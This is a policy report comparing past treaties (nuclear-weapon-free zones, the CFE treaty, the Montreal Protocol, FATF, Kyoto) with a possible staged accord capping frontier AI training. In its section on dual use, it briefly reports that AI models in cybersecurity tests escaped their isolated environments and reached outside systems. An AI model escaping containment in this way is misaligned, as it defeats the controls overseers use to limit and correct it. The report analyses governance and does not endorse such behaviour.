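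The United States has signed the protocols to Rarotonga, Pelindaba and Central Asia, but the Senate has never approved them. *Senate Treaty Document 112-3* put Pelindaba's protocols before the Senate in 2011. Britain and France also held back from signing the Central Asian protocol for years. World Politics Review's *Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone* describes British, French and American concerns about loopholes. A major concern was the article preserving members' obligations under earlier treaties, because some members had a defence pact with Russia that might have been used to justify bringing nuclear weapons back. All five powers signed the protocol in 2014, and all but the United States later ratified it.

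France's conduct in the South Pacific suggests that a nuclear power will join a regional test ban once it no longer needs to test. France tested weapons in Polynesia for a decade after the Treaty of Rarotonga opened for signature, finished its last series in January 1996, and signed the treaty's protocols that March. Protests in the region made testing politically harder, but France accepted the ban only when it no longer needed the tests.

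### Did the zones restrain anyone?

The standard objection to the zones is that they bound states that didn't have nuclear weapons and mostly didn't want them. The two clearest exceptions support the objection, because both countries decided to disarm before their regional treaties were opened for signature. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before Pelindaba opened for signature. Kazakhstan inherited about 1,400 Soviet strategic warheads, and the last of these left in 1995, eleven years before the Central Asian treaty.

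A promise from a state without weapons can still be valuable. Argentina and Brazil were capable of building a bomb, and their entry opened formerly secret plants to lasting inspection. To build one, a future government in either country would have to expel or deceive the inspectors, and its neighbours would have grounds to object. The zones are better evidence that agreements can preserve restraint than that they can create it, and a cap on frontier AI would have to create it.

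The Middle East has no nuclear-weapon-free zone, and it is the region where creating one would have required changing the status quo. Iran and Egypt proposed a zone at the United Nations in 1974. The NPT's members endorsed the idea in 1995 as part of the deal to extend the treaty indefinitely, and in 2010 they agreed to hold a conference on it in 2012. That conference never met, and the dispute contributed to the failure of the 2015 NPT review. A separate UN conference has met since 2019, without Israel or the United States.

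Most observers believe Israel has nuclear weapons, though it has never confirmed this. It argues that peace and recognition must come before disarmament, while Arab governments want it to join the NPT first. The neighbouring African zone offered an example, and the preamble to its treaty, Pelindaba, expressly favours a zone in the Middle East. A waiver clause like Tlatelolco's would let the other states in the region begin without Israel, but this would achieve little because they have already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT.

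A related dispute is whether the nuclear-weapon-free zones deserve credit for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the global ban that 122 states adopted in 2017. The case that they do is substantial. Most of the treaty's parties belong to a zone, and four of the six countries that led the diplomatic push (Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa) are in Latin America or Africa. Through the zones, diplomats had also become used to agreeing on a ban before the nuclear powers were ready to join.

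The opposing view is that the zones and the ban share a cause, since governments that never wanted nuclear weapons would naturally sign both. Austria and Ireland, the other two leaders, belong to no zone. Australia belongs to one but depends on American nuclear protection and has not joined the ban. These cases suggest that military alliances matter more than zone membership. The zones probably made the ban easier to draft and gave its supporters a ready network, but they may have changed few governments' positions, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the ban.

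### A limit on the major powers themselves

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited weapons that major powers already had in large numbers. The 16 members of NATO and the six remaining members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed it in November 1990. Each alliance could keep at most 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals.

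Earlier steps had helped bring about the CFE treaty. East and West had negotiated over troop cuts in central Europe from 1973 to 1989 without result, but the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections of military exercises in 1986 and much more intrusive inspections in 1987, under a treaty with the United States on intermediate-range missiles. Political change mattered more, though. Mikhail Gorbachev had announced large unilateral cuts in 1988, and by the time of signing the Warsaw Pact was falling apart. The CFE treaty, like the zones, partly formalized a choice its members had already made.

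The treaty still had real effects. Members exchanged detailed inventories every year, and inspectors could visit declared sites at short notice; hosts had no right to refuse. By the end of 1995, members had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons. But before signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the limits didn't apply. It later pledged to destroy some of them.

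The parties adapted the CFE treaty repeatedly. After the Soviet Union broke up, its successors divided its quota among themselves in 1992. In 1996 the parties loosened the limits on Russian forces near the Caucasus and in the north. The treaty also helped produce another agreement that year, when Bosnia, Croatia and Yugoslavia used its five weapon categories as the basis for their own arms limits after the Bosnian war.

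The largest revision, an adapted treaty signed in 1999, never took effect. The original ceilings assumed two balanced alliances, but one had dissolved and its former members were joining the other. The adapted treaty set separate limits for each country and required all 30 parties to ratify it. Russia did, but NATO members refused to do so unless Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had committed to do at the signing. Russia complained that NATO was expanding and that its new Baltic members were under no CFE limits. The old ceilings therefore stayed in force long after the military balance they assumed had ended.

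Russia suspended its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in December 2007. It fought a war with Georgia the next year, invaded Ukraine in 2014, and launched a far larger invasion in 2022. It formally left the treaty in November 2023, and NATO's members suspended their own participation in response. Inspections worked well while both sides wanted them, but they could not make either side keep limits it no longer thought served its security. Most members of the nuclear-weapon-free zones have never faced that test, because they have seldom wanted the weapons they gave up.

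## How have international rules for private industries tightened?

Arms control treaties bind governments, but companies develop most frontier AI. Agreements between governments to restrict what private industries can make, sell or do are closer precedents in this respect. Four of these grew stricter over the years: those on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, air pollution in Europe, the safety of merchant ships, and money laundering. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases began much like the ozone agreement but stalled.

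Rules tightened fastest where the countries that were home to the main producers joined early, outsiders lost something they valued, and members could set stricter limits without ratifying a new treaty each time.

| Agreement | Were the main producers' countries inside? | What did outsiders lose? | Who could tighten the rules? | Main steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ozone layer | Yes | Trade in the restricted chemicals | The parties, by vote if necessary | 1985, 1987, 1990, 1992, 2016 |
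| European air pollution | Most, but some large polluters skipped the first sulphur protocol | Little beyond reputation | Only the countries that ratified each new protocol | 1979, 1985, 1994, 1999, 2012 |
| Ship inspection | Countries with busy ports were; many countries that register ships were not | Time, and sometimes access to ports | Each region's maritime authorities | 1978, 1982, then frequent amendments |
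| Money laundering | Most large financial centres were | Easy dealings with foreign banks | The members of the Financial Action Task Force | 1989, 1990, 2000, 2001, 2012 |
| Kyoto Protocol | No; the United States stayed out and China had no target | Nothing | The parties, if three-quarters of them ratified | 1997, 2005, 2012, 2020 |

### The ozone layer

Companies once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists suggested that these chemicals break down the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its members to do research and share information but set no limits on CFCs. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 added those limits.

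The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1988) originally required each country to freeze its CFC consumption at its 1986 level and then halve it in two stages. The *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), which the parties agreed in London, replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, the parties brought the phase-out forward by four years, with exceptions for uses they agreed were essential.

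| At the start of | Limit under Montreal (1987) | Limit under London (1990) | Limit under Copenhagen (1992) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1994 | 80% | 100% | 25% |
| 1995 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| 1999 | 50% | 15% | 0% |
| 2000 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of each country's consumption in 1986. London dropped the first 20% cut, giving companies more time at the start in return for a much stricter end point.

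The parties could move this quickly because of a clause on adjustments. They must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits, provided that the countries in favour account for at least half of the parties' total consumption. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after the UN sends out formal notice, and no country has to ratify it. The London adjustments took effect after just over eight months, and those of December 1995 after eight, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

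Adjustments apply only to chemicals already on the protocol's list. Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. A government can therefore refuse controls on a new chemical, but it can't opt out of faster cuts to one it has already agreed to control.

An amendment agreed in London also changed the voting rule. Under the consolidated *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), a two-thirds vote must now include majorities of both the developing countries and the others. This was a drawback of widening the agreement, since developing countries as a group could now block stricter limits.

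The Montreal Protocol also had a minimum participation clause. It could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 members that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world CFC consumption in 1986, so countries that hardly used CFCs could not bring it into force on their own. Enough members ratified in time for the protocol to start on 1 January 1989.

The treaty restricted trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing CFCs from them in 1990 and, under the amended text, stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. Members also agreed to ban imports of listed products containing CFCs, and considered banning goods made using CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics. These measures discouraged leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to places where the restriction does not apply. A factory had little to gain by moving to a non-member if it could no longer sell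 to members.

The trade rules apply chemical by chemical. A protocol member that refuses an amendment counts as a non-member for the chemicals in that amendment, so it loses trade in them. The rules exempt a non-member that can show it is keeping to the limits.

Poorer countries needed a different incentive to join. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons (related chemicals used in fire extinguishers) per person could delay compliance by ten years. In London the parties also created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer members pay the agreed extra costs of switching. If a developing country can't comply because the money or technology hasn't arrived, it can notify the other parties, who must then meet to discuss the problem before starting non-compliance proceedings against it. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had agreed on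 the fund, and every UN member is now a party.

### Did the ozone agreement make its own next steps easier?

The American company DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, led the industry's opposition to further controls until 1986, according to Smith (1998), and then lobbied for a stronger agreement to be reached quickly. Its reasons were partly commercial. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, estimate that the American ban on CFCs in spray cans in the 1970s had cost US producers about 20% of the global market, while European producers kept selling them. CFCs had also become barely profitable. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, but customers would pay that only if governments restricted CFCs, which is why DuPont had shelved its research on substitutes in the early 1980s.

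Patents and scientific articles on substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals increased sharply after the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) counted those that mention any of 14 candidate substitutes and compared them with those on industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. Patents on the substitutes rose by about 400% and articles by about 500%, though a different statistical method gave smaller increases of 135% and 180%. Patents climbed gradually over several years, whereas they would probably have jumped as soon as governments signed if companies had been hiding finished substitutes. The gradual rise is therefore evidence against the common claim that the substitutes were ready before the negotiations, which would mean that the protocol required little.

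The two accounts can be reconciled. Chemists had known about the molecules for decades, but companies still had to test whether they were toxic, find ways to make them cheaply, and adapt equipment to them. The first cuts were also easy, because companies could recycle CFCs or use less of them. Dugoua argues that modest but binding limits pushed companies to do the harder testing and development, which made a full phase-out easier to accept in 1990 and 1992.

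This is unusually good evidence that an early agreement made a stricter one more likely, but from March 1988 companies may have expected strict national laws even without the Montreal Protocol. That month, scientists attributed the ozone hole over Antarctica to CFCs, and DuPont announced that it would phase them out. Dugoua found that patents rose about as much for substitutes with no consumer uses, which makes pressure from shoppers an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out fear of national laws.

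Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which were adopted as substitutes, don't harm the ozone layer, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. In Kigali in 2016, the parties agreed to cut HFCs, even though these gases are a climate problem rather than an ozone one. Most richer countries must cut their HFC consumption from 90% of a baseline in 2019 to 15% in 2036. Most developing countries freeze theirs in 2024 and reach 20% in 2045, while a smaller group, including India and the Gulf states, starts four years later and reaches 15% in 2047. Kigali was an amendment, so each country had to ratify it, but the parties didn't need to renegotiate the existing fund, trade rules and reporting system.

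### Air pollution in Europe

Scientists showed in the 1960s that sulphur from central European chimneys was acidifying Scandinavian lakes. Thirty-two countries on both sides of the Iron Curtain signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution in 1979 under the UN Economic Commission for Europe, whose members include the United States and Canada (UNECE (2019)). Like the Vienna Convention, this convention set no numerical limits. It now has 51 parties and eight protocols.

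The *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* (1985) set the first limit. It required every party to cut its sulphur emissions, or the amount that crossed its borders, to at least 30% below 1980 levels by 1993. The flat rate was simple to negotiate, but it ignored how much damage each country's sulphur did and how much it would cost to cut. Britain, Poland and the United States, all large emitters, did not sign and lost only some goodwill.

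By 1993 the members' combined emissions had fallen by more than half, far more than they had promised. Much of this would probably have happened without the protocol. West Germany had passed strict rules for power stations in 1983, after alarm about its dying forests, and France was replacing oil and coal with nuclear power. Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova (2005) tried to separate the protocol's effect from differences between the countries that joined and those that didn't. They found that members had reduced their emissions, but they could detect no effect of the protocol itself.

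The political scientist Marc Levy was more positive in 1993. He compared the protocols to a charity's public board of donors' pledges, since governments that had signed could embarrass those that hadn't. He also stressed the convention's research, which persuaded some governments that pollution was harming their own forests and lakes. Statistical tests of the 30% cut could easily miss the research's effect, because it influenced members and non-members alike.

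Research also changed the form of the next agreement. Scientists mapped how much acid different soils and lakes could absorb each year without long-term harm, called the critical load. AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* describes how these maps supported negotiations for the 1994 sulphur protocol. Negotiators aimed to close about 60% of the gap between the sulphur falling on each area and its critical load, and used computer models to find the cheapest set of national cuts. Britain, which had refused a 30% cut in 1985, accepted cuts of 50% by 2000 and 80% by 2010, while some southern countries barely had to cut.

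Setting different targets for each country therefore brought in a large polluter that had stayed out under a uniform rule, much as Gilligan's model predicts. The maps were possible because the convention had created a shared monitoring network, which got its own funding protocol in 1984. The network would have existed without the flat 30% cut, so the information-sharing stage deserves more credit for the 1994 agreement than the first limit.

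Even the 1994 targets may have required little. In 2003, the economists Michael Finus and Sigve Tjøtta estimated that the targets were generally weaker than the cuts countries would have found worthwhile on their own. Britain, for instance, was already moving from coal to gas. Later steps covered more pollutants but took years to take effect, because each needed ratification. The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999 came into force in 2005, and its 2012 revision in 2019.

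### Inspecting ships in port

A shipowner can register a ship in almost any country. That country, called the flag state, is responsible for the ship's safety, but some flag states earn fees from registration and check very little. Port-state control adds a second check by letting countries inspect foreign ships in their ports against international safety standards and hold them until the owners fix serious defects.

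If only one port is strict, though, ships can go to another. European countries therefore began to coordinate their inspections. Eight North Sea states signed a memorandum in The Hague in 1978, mainly about conditions for crews. That March the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany, and public anger over the oil spill pushed governments towards a wider agreement on safety and pollution. According to the Paris MoU's timeline (2021), 14 maritime authorities adopted the Paris Memorandum of Understanding in January 1982. It now covers 27 authorities in Canada and most of coastal Europe, although Russia is suspended.

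The memorandum enforced conventions that governments had already negotiated at the International Maritime Organization and the International Labour Organization, and created few safety standards of its own. Under its rule of "no more favourable treatment", inspectors hold a ship to these conventions even if its flag state never ratified them. A flag state could therefore no longer protect its shipowners from a convention by staying out of it, at least on voyages to Europe.

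France developed a shared database of inspections for the group in 1982. According to Deutsche Flagge's *History • Mission*, inspectors now know a ship's record before it arrives. A ship that left Lisbon with unrepaired defects can expect an inspection in Rotterdam. Inspectors can also see when a colleague has recently checked a well-run ship, and leave it alone. Ports compete for traffic, so governments would have been reluctant to inspect strictly if doing so had delayed every ship.

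At first, each authority undertook to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that visited it. Since 2011, the group has divided inspections across the whole region according to risk. High-risk ships are due for inspection about every six months, while the lowest-risk ships can go two years or more. Members can also ban repeatedly detained ships from every port in the region. They adopted the 46th amendment to *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* in May 2025, and it took effect less than two months later. An EU directive makes these decisions legally binding for EU members, so a technical committee of maritime officials can tighten the rules without new treaties.

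Other regions modelled their own agreements on the Paris one, according to *Regional Memoranda of Understanding*, a page by EMSA, the EU's maritime safety agency. Latin American authorities signed an agreement in 1992 and Asian and Pacific authorities signed one in 1993. The Caribbean, the Mediterranean, the Indian Ocean, West and Central Africa, the Black Sea and the Gulf followed. These regions could adopt the Paris methods easily because the global conventions already supplied the standards. They also had reason to act quickly, since ships that Europe turned away might otherwise come to them.

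Regions still differ in how often they inspect, so a substandard ship can still avoid scrutiny by trading where controls are looser. Fewer ships sink now than in 1982, but better navigation and construction also contributed, and it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from inspections.

### From a G7 group to a global blacklist

Money laundering presents a similar problem, because criminals can move money to whichever country checks it least. The G7, a group of large rich democracies, set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to keep drug money out of banks. It began with 16 members, including the United States, Switzerland and Luxembourg, so most large financial centres belonged from the start.

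The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) wrote its 40 Recommendations within a year of its founding. Under them, governments should, for example, make banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments. The recommendations are not a treaty, so FATF members can revise them without asking any parliament to ratify the changes. Members added rules on terrorist financing almost immediately after the attacks of September 2001, and rules on the financing of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in 2012.

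FATF members first assessed themselves, in 1991, and then moved to mutual evaluations, in which experts from other member countries examine each country's laws and how well they work. Since 1993, governments have set up nine regional bodies, from the Caribbean to Central Africa, that extend the system to countries outside the group. Each body evaluates its own members, and by 2004 all had agreed to use the FATF's method. According to FATF's *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), the network covered 205 countries and jurisdictions. The regional bodies take part in FATF meetings, but only full members decide on the standards, so most countries in the network follow rules that others can tighten.

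The FATF puts pressure on countries by listing them publicly. In 2000 it began to name countries with weak controls, and all 23 that it named eventually came off that list. It then built a more formal process, in which a country faces review if, for instance, it falls clearly short on at least 20 of the 40 Recommendations. Countries that agree to a plan of reforms go on what is commonly called the grey list. The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against the worst cases. By February 2019 it had publicly identified 69 countries under the newer process, and 44 of them had made enough reforms to be released from it.

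Those numbers come from the FATF itself, and countries might have reformed anyway. Independent studies suggest that listing has an effect. Julia Morse (2019) found that listed countries brought their laws on terrorist financing into line with FATF standards faster than others. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Banks impose much of this penalty themselves, without governments having to enact sanctions, because dealing with a listed country means more checks and more risk.

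The reforms' effect on crime is less certain. To test the rules for their 2014 book *Global Shell Games*, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and J. C. Sharman posed as customers and asked thousands of firms around the world to set up anonymous companies. Firms in tax havens asked for proper identification more often than those in rich countries. American firms did particularly badly, yet the FATF has never listed the United States.

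The pressure has been uneven in other ways too. The editorial *When the FATF comes calling* notes that the original list shrank until it consisted almost entirely of small island nations, and that the FATF was severely criticized for this. Later lists have included larger economies such as Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa. Russia and Israel were both on the first list and later became members. Even so, the system works best against countries that need access to American and European banks more than those banks need them.

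### The Kyoto Protocol

Climate negotiators followed the ozone model quite closely. A framework convention in 1992 set general aims, and the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 added limits for industrialised countries. It required them to cut their combined greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level in 2008–2012. Developing countries, including China, had no targets, and the negotiators expected later rounds to go further.

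The United States, then the largest emitter, never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. In July 1997 the US Senate had voted 95–0 against any treaty that limited American emissions without also binding developing countries. President Clinton's government signed the protocol but did not submit it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Like the Montreal Protocol, Kyoto had a participation clause. It required ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised countries that together accounted for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States accounted for 36%, so without it the others could reach 55% only if Russia ratified. Russia did so in 2004, after the EU had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. The protocol took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

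Kyoto had no trade measures against non-members, so countries could stay out without penalty. Members could also leave with little consequence. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30% penalty. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, avoided this requirement by withdrawing, a decision it announced in 2011.

Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2012) found evidence of leakage. They estimated that Kyoto commitments reduced domestic emissions by about 7% in the countries that made them. But these countries also imported more goods whose production caused emissions elsewhere, and their total carbon footprint, which includes imports, did not fall.

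The procedure for tightening Kyoto's targets greatly delayed the next round. In Doha in 2012, the remaining participants agreed to cut their emissions to at least 18% below the 1990 level over 2013–2020. Japan, Russia and New Zealand took no new targets. Three-quarters of Kyoto's parties had to ratify the change as an amendment, and it entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. A comparable step under the Montreal Protocol had taken eight months.

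An adjustment clause might have saved those eight years, but it probably wouldn't have made Kyoto as successful as the Montreal Protocol. CFCs were a billion-dollar-a-year business with a few large producers, which expected to profit from the substitutes. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, and their producers had no similar prospect of profiting from alternatives. Governments accepted trade bans and majority votes on CFCs partly because they expected compliance to be affordable. If Kyoto had included equally strong measures, even fewer countries might have joined.

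Kyoto did help produce a regional policy that has grown stricter. The EU started its emissions trading system in 2005, partly to meet its Kyoto target, and has since repeatedly lowered the cap on emissions by majority vote. In January 2026 it began to charge for the carbon emitted in making imported steel, cement and some other goods, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. Unlike Kyoto, this charge gives exporters outside the EU a reason to want carbon pricing in their own countries.

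## How does frontier AI differ from what earlier agreements limited?

Earlier agreements limited things such as warheads, tanks and CFCs, which officials could count and which changed slowly. Frontier AI improves within months, a finished model costs almost nothing to copy, and companies, scientists and armies all want it. These differences mostly count against a staged approach, because they make waiting between steps riskier. The main difference in its favour is that training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, which very few companies can make.

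### Speed

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete, rating each task by how long it took people to do. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed this horizon doubling every four months.

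At that rate, the horizon would double nine times during a three-year negotiation, growing by a factor of 512. If a model could do eight hours of a person's work when the talks opened, its successor at the signing could do 4,096 hours, or about two years of full-time work. This is an extrapolation. The table applies the same rate to the time that some earlier steps took.

| Step | Time | Doublings | Growth in task length |
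| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| London ozone adjustments, from agreement to effect | 8 months | 2 | 4 times |
| From the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol | 30 months | 7.5 | About 180 times |
| A three-year negotiation | 36 months | 9 | 512 times |
| Kyoto Protocol, from adoption to effect | 86 months | 21.5 | About 3 million times |

The Kyoto figure is too large to believe, and even the three-year figure depends heavily on the doubling time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence for a doubling time of seven months before a possible acceleration in 2024. At that rate, the three-year factor is only about 35.

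The doubling time seems fairly robust to changes in method. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even small changes compound, however, so a doubling time 10% longer would reduce the factor of 512 to about 290, and one 10% shorter would raise it to about 1,000.

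The meaning of a longer time horizon is less clear. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

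In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Models did worse on the update's tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks imply, and that at OpenAI the task length grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations predicted.

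Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests the opposite. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, although training compute had not been growing any faster. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the company's own research, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes how uncertain that share is. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Some of the scores came from models that Anthropic had not released, so negotiators who looked only at public models would have missed part of the acceleration.

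Negotiators therefore can't rely on a factor of 512, but a factor of 35 would still leave a treaty's definitions badly out of date. Agreements can include faster ways to change their rules, as the Montreal Protocol and the Paris memorandum on ship inspection did. An AI accord could similarly let a technical committee revise its tests and thresholds. But members of the two earlier agreements already shared a goal, whereas a frontier state would have to let the committee tighten limits on its most valuable companies.

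### How efficiency gains erode a threshold

A ton of CFCs does as much damage to the ozone layer now as it did in 1987, so a limit in tons still limits the same amount of damage. Models trained below a fixed compute threshold can become more capable over time, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient every year. A capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today, the level at which the EU's extra duties begin, would take 10^25 ÷ 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, after three years. If efficiency grew sixfold every year instead, it would take about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

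The number of chips needed falls just as fast. The last column assumes that H100s run at 40% of their peak speed.

| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after three years | H100s needed to finish in 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10^25 | 9,600 |
| 2.7 times | 5.1 × 10^23 | 490 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^23 | 360 |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^22 | 45 |
| 50 times | 8 × 10^19 | Less than 1 |

The figure of six comes from Ho and colleagues, who used 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They assume C = *k* log F + *b*, where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, *k* is how much capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. From three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, they estimate that *k* is about 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. The natural logarithm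 of the compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, each year, so the compute itself falls by a factor of about six.

That estimate is very uncertain because few models were available for measuring *k*. Estimates from individual Llama families range from no gain to 50 times a year. Estimating *k* from all models with known training compute gives 2.7 to 3.5 times a year, but this probably understates the gains because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year.

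The simple arithmetic may also exaggerate what small developers can do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many of the efficiency gains from better algorithms appear only in large training runs. An earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient over a decade, but for a run of 10^16 FLOP the gain could have been as little as 20 times. That run is tiny compared with any in the table, so it is unclear how much this would help an accord. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that gains may depend on scale but had too little data to test this.

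Erosion affects reporting rules and caps differently. A duty to report the largest training runs can keep the same threshold for years, because it will still cover frontier training runs as long as their developers keep using more compute. A cap meant to keep a dangerous capability out of reach has to fall every year to have the same effect. Each new vote under the Montreal Protocol reduced CFCs, whereas members of an AI accord might have to vote repeatedly for lower caps just to preserve the original limit's effect. Each lower cap would also cover more companies and universities.

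Barnett therefore argues that stopping AI progress for more than a few months would probably also require limits on research into general-purpose AI. He says developers could also get around a cap by spreading one training run across many small clusters of chips, or by getting more out of an existing model by letting it run for longer on each problem. Limits on research would be far more intrusive than limits on chips, and no earlier agreement in this series offers much guidance. The closest example is the African nuclear-weapon-free zone's ban on research into explosive devices, which covers a much narrower subject.

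### Dual use

Tanks have almost no civilian use, so the countries that destroyed them under the CFE treaty gave up little besides military strength. The same Nvidia AI chips, by contrast, can train a customer-service chatbot, predict the shapes of proteins or analyse pictures from spy satellites, and their owner can switch between these tasks without changing the hardware.

The models are just as versatile. One that is good at finding flaws in software can help a bank repair them or help an intruder get in. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in cybersecurity tests had escaped their isolated environments and reached outside systems, and Anthropic reported similar cases, according to Business Standard. An agreement could not remove the ability to find flaws from the version attackers use while leaving it in the version defenders use.

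A country that stops training stronger models therefore gives up future profits, scientific results and military advantages. Governments may also fear that a rival will gain whatever they give up. Business Standard quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI wins" while rejecting calls to slow down.

Barnett expects that the longer governments wait to limit AI, the more they will give up by doing so. Businesses and armed forces will come to depend on AI, and investors are already paying for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. This is nearly the opposite of Hale's catalytic cooperation, in which early action makes later action easier. If governments adopt a reporting duty now and plan a cap for 2032, the cap may be harder to accept by then for reasons unrelated to the reporting duty.

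However, a cap on training need not take away what people already use. Under the regime Barnett describes, companies could keep running existing models, provided these were not catastrophically dangerous. Hospitals and software firms would keep their current tools and lose only the improvements they had expected. This greatly reduces what most users would give up, but it helps developers and armed forces less, because they care most about the next generation of models.

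Nuclear technology is also dual-use, and Argentina and Brazil kept their reactors and enrichment plants while renouncing bombs. Their inspectors could rely on a physical difference, because a bomb needs uranium enriched much further than most reactor fuel. Nobody has found an equally clear line between a civilian AI model and a military one.

### Copying

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model responds. According to Barnett, the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Sending that much data over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. Unlike a warhead, a model can be stolen by copying it, which leaves the original in place.

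Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can run on a few chips in a single cluster. A government therefore has to watch a small number of huge facilities to keep a dangerous model from being created, but it may have to watch thousands of small ones to keep people from using a model that already exists.

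A government also could not easily prove that it had given up such a model. Under the CFE treaty, inspectors could watch members cut up tanks and then compare the wreckage with the inventories. But developers store many copies of a model's weights during ordinary training, and deleting one copy is no evidence that the others are gone. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

Some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download. These open-weight releases let researchers examine a model and people in poorer countries use it without depending on a foreign company. The releases are also permanent in practice, because a later accord could forbid new ones but couldn't recall the copies already on private computers, including those in countries outside the accord. Users can also train a downloaded model further, and may remove its safeguards.

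This makes the order of steps more important than it was for CFCs. The parties to the Montreal Protocol allowed production for several more years before stopping it, and the ozone layer could still begin to recover. If an AI accord requires only reporting in its first years and someone releases a dangerous model during that time, a strict cap adopted afterward can prevent only later models.

But having a model does not give its holder the means to build a better one. A thief who copied the best weights in 2026 would still need an enormous number of chips to train a rival to the models of 2029, or to run millions of copies at once. Copying is therefore a reason to limit training rather than rely on removing dangerous models later.

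### Can company pledges replace state duties?

Since companies build most frontier AI, governments could leave them to limit themselves. The US government has largely chosen this course. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard describes its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.
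2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
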